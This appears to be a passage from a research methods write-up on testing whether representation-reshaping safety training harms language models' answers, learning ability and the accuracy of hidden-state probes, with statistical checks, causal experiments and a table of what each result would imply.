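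Averaging several answers per question reduces the noise further, because some of it comes from randomness in the answers. On the mathematics benchmark MATH500, Wang found that the standard error from this randomness was usually at least twice that from the choice of questions. If the same held on GSM8K, averaging eight answers per problem would lower the paired standard error from 1.19 to about 0.65. Setting the temperature to zero, so that the model always picks its most probable token, is a poor substitute because it measures a different average.

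Failing to find a significant loss doesn't prove there is none. To support a claim of "no loss", *Concise-9B* (2026) uses an equivalence test, which requires the whole 90% interval of the difference to lie within a chosen margin. The GSM8K scores that Zou and colleagues report for Llama-3, 78.6 before circuit breaking and 78.5 after, would pass this test with a one-point margin only if fewer than about 4% of the answers had changed, and they don't report that share.

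Paraphrases of a question don't count as additional questions when calculating standard errors. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* resamples each question together with all its paraphrases. It also cites a 2026 finding by Messing that the standard errors reported in typical evaluations are 40 to 60% too small.

### Learning a new task

To test plasticity, the laboratory can fine-tune each model on a new task, using the same data in the same order for the same number of steps. Liu and colleagues measure the geometry before fine-tuning, so that the result can't influence the choice of measure. The test needs at least two tasks, one unrelated to harm and one that depends on distinctions within harmful subjects, such as toxicology, where the theory predicts the most difficulty.

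Researchers should also record each model's score before training, since a model that starts lower may end lower without learning more slowly. They should save the score at several points during training too, because a model that learns slowly can catch up by the end. They should choose the learning rate separately for each model, from the same small set. If safety training has increased the norm of the hidden states, a rate that suits the original model may be too high for the reshaped one, and the difference would look like lost plasticity.

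### Probes

Each probe needs three scores on the changed model: the shares of harmful and harmless texts that the frozen probe flags at its old threshold, the frozen probe's AUROC, and the AUROC of a refitted probe. A classifier that uses only the words of the prompt provides a baseline that changes to the model can't affect. If the refitted probe's AUROC falls to this baseline, the probe no longer gets any information from the hidden states beyond what the wording provides.

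The test texts must be the same before and after training. Tsatsos set thresholds that flagged 90% of the unsafe prompts in XSTest, but on the same models those thresholds flagged only 19 to 34% of the toxic prompts in OR-Bench. Someone who changed both the test set and the model could mistake such a drop for damage caused by the training.

Refitted probes can also seem more accurate than they are. With 450 prompts and 4,096 entries per hidden state, a linear probe can usually fit any set of labels perfectly, including random ones. Testing only on new types of prompt, as Tsatsos does, keeps this overfitting from inflating the score. As a further check, Liu and colleagues suggest shuffling the labels, which should bring AUROC on new prompts down to about 0.5. At least one probe should distinguish between kinds of harm, because those distinctions are the most likely to be lost.

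### A causal test

If rank and ability fall together, something else may have caused both. To test this, one can restore the rank without weakening the safety training and check whether ability recovers. The squared-cosine penalty that Liu and colleagues use is suitable for this. For states of equal length, the penalty is roughly 1 divided by the bias-corrected participation ratio, so reducing the penalty raises that ratio directly. Effective rank may not rise with it, so both need to be measured.

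The experiment needs four versions of the model: the original and the reshaped model, each with and without the penalty. Adding the penalty to the original would show whether the penalty alone helps or harms the model. Zhang and colleagues found that a similar penalty during pretraining slightly lowered benchmark scores. The penalty should apply to the texts whose rank has fallen, and attacks should succeed equally often against the two reshaped versions. If the penalty restores both rank and the lost ability in the reshaped model but does not improve the original, low rank becomes a much more plausible cause of the loss.

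Restoring rank may be difficult. Sun and colleagues replaced their usual penalty on a later part of their vision model with a penalty on low variance in an earlier part. In a single run, the effective rank rose from 4.65 to 27.90 where the new penalty applied, but fell from 7.74 to 2.96 in the model's predictions. When they tried to repair nearly collapsed models in other experiments, a stronger correction didn't always work better. A laboratory should therefore try several strengths and measure rank in later layers as well.

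The opposite experiment lowers effective rank without any safety data. One can shrink chosen directions of the original model's hidden states at one layer with a fixed linear map, then briefly train the later layers on ordinary text so that they can adapt. The choice of directions matters. Li and colleagues removed the fifty longest directions from OLMo-2-7B, and its accuracy on science questions stayed at 0.970. The experiment therefore needs two versions with the same effective rank, one that shrinks the directions that safety training shrank and one that shrinks others. If only the first version reduces the model's abilities, the cause is the shrinking of those particular directions, and effective rank would be a poor predictor of the damage.

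### What each result would imply

The table assumes that the intervals are narrow enough to support each finding. "Unchanged" means that the result passed an equivalence test. The same model could show several patterns. If the control with output-level safety training shows the same damage, the damage comes from safety training in general, not from reshaping.

| Result for the reshaped model | "The cost is small" | "The cost is real but unseen" | "Rank and anisotropy say little" |
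|---|---|---|---|
| Geometry on harmless text, answers, learning and probes all unchanged | Supported | Weakened | Not tested |
| Rank falls on harmless text, but answers and learning are unchanged | Supported | Weakened | Supported |
| Near-boundary answers get worse, but ordinary answers and rank on ordinary text are unchanged | True only of ordinary requests | Supported, with local damage | Supported for rank on ordinary text |
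| Frozen probes fail, but refitted ones work | Supported for abilities, with extra work for monitoring | Supported only for existing monitors | Supported if rank is unchanged |
| Refitted probes can't tell kinds of harm apart, and harmful states have collapsed | Weakened for monitoring | Supported for monitoring | Weakened, if rank or total variance on harmful text revealed the collapse |
| Learning slows, and restoring rank repairs it | Weakened | Supported | Weakened |
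| Learning slows, and restoring rank doesn't help | Weakened | Supported, but with another cause | Supported |
| Shrinking the same directions without safety data slows learning, but shrinking others doesn't | Weakened if reshaping also slows learning | Supported if reshaping also slows learning | Supported for total rank, but not for measures of particular directions |
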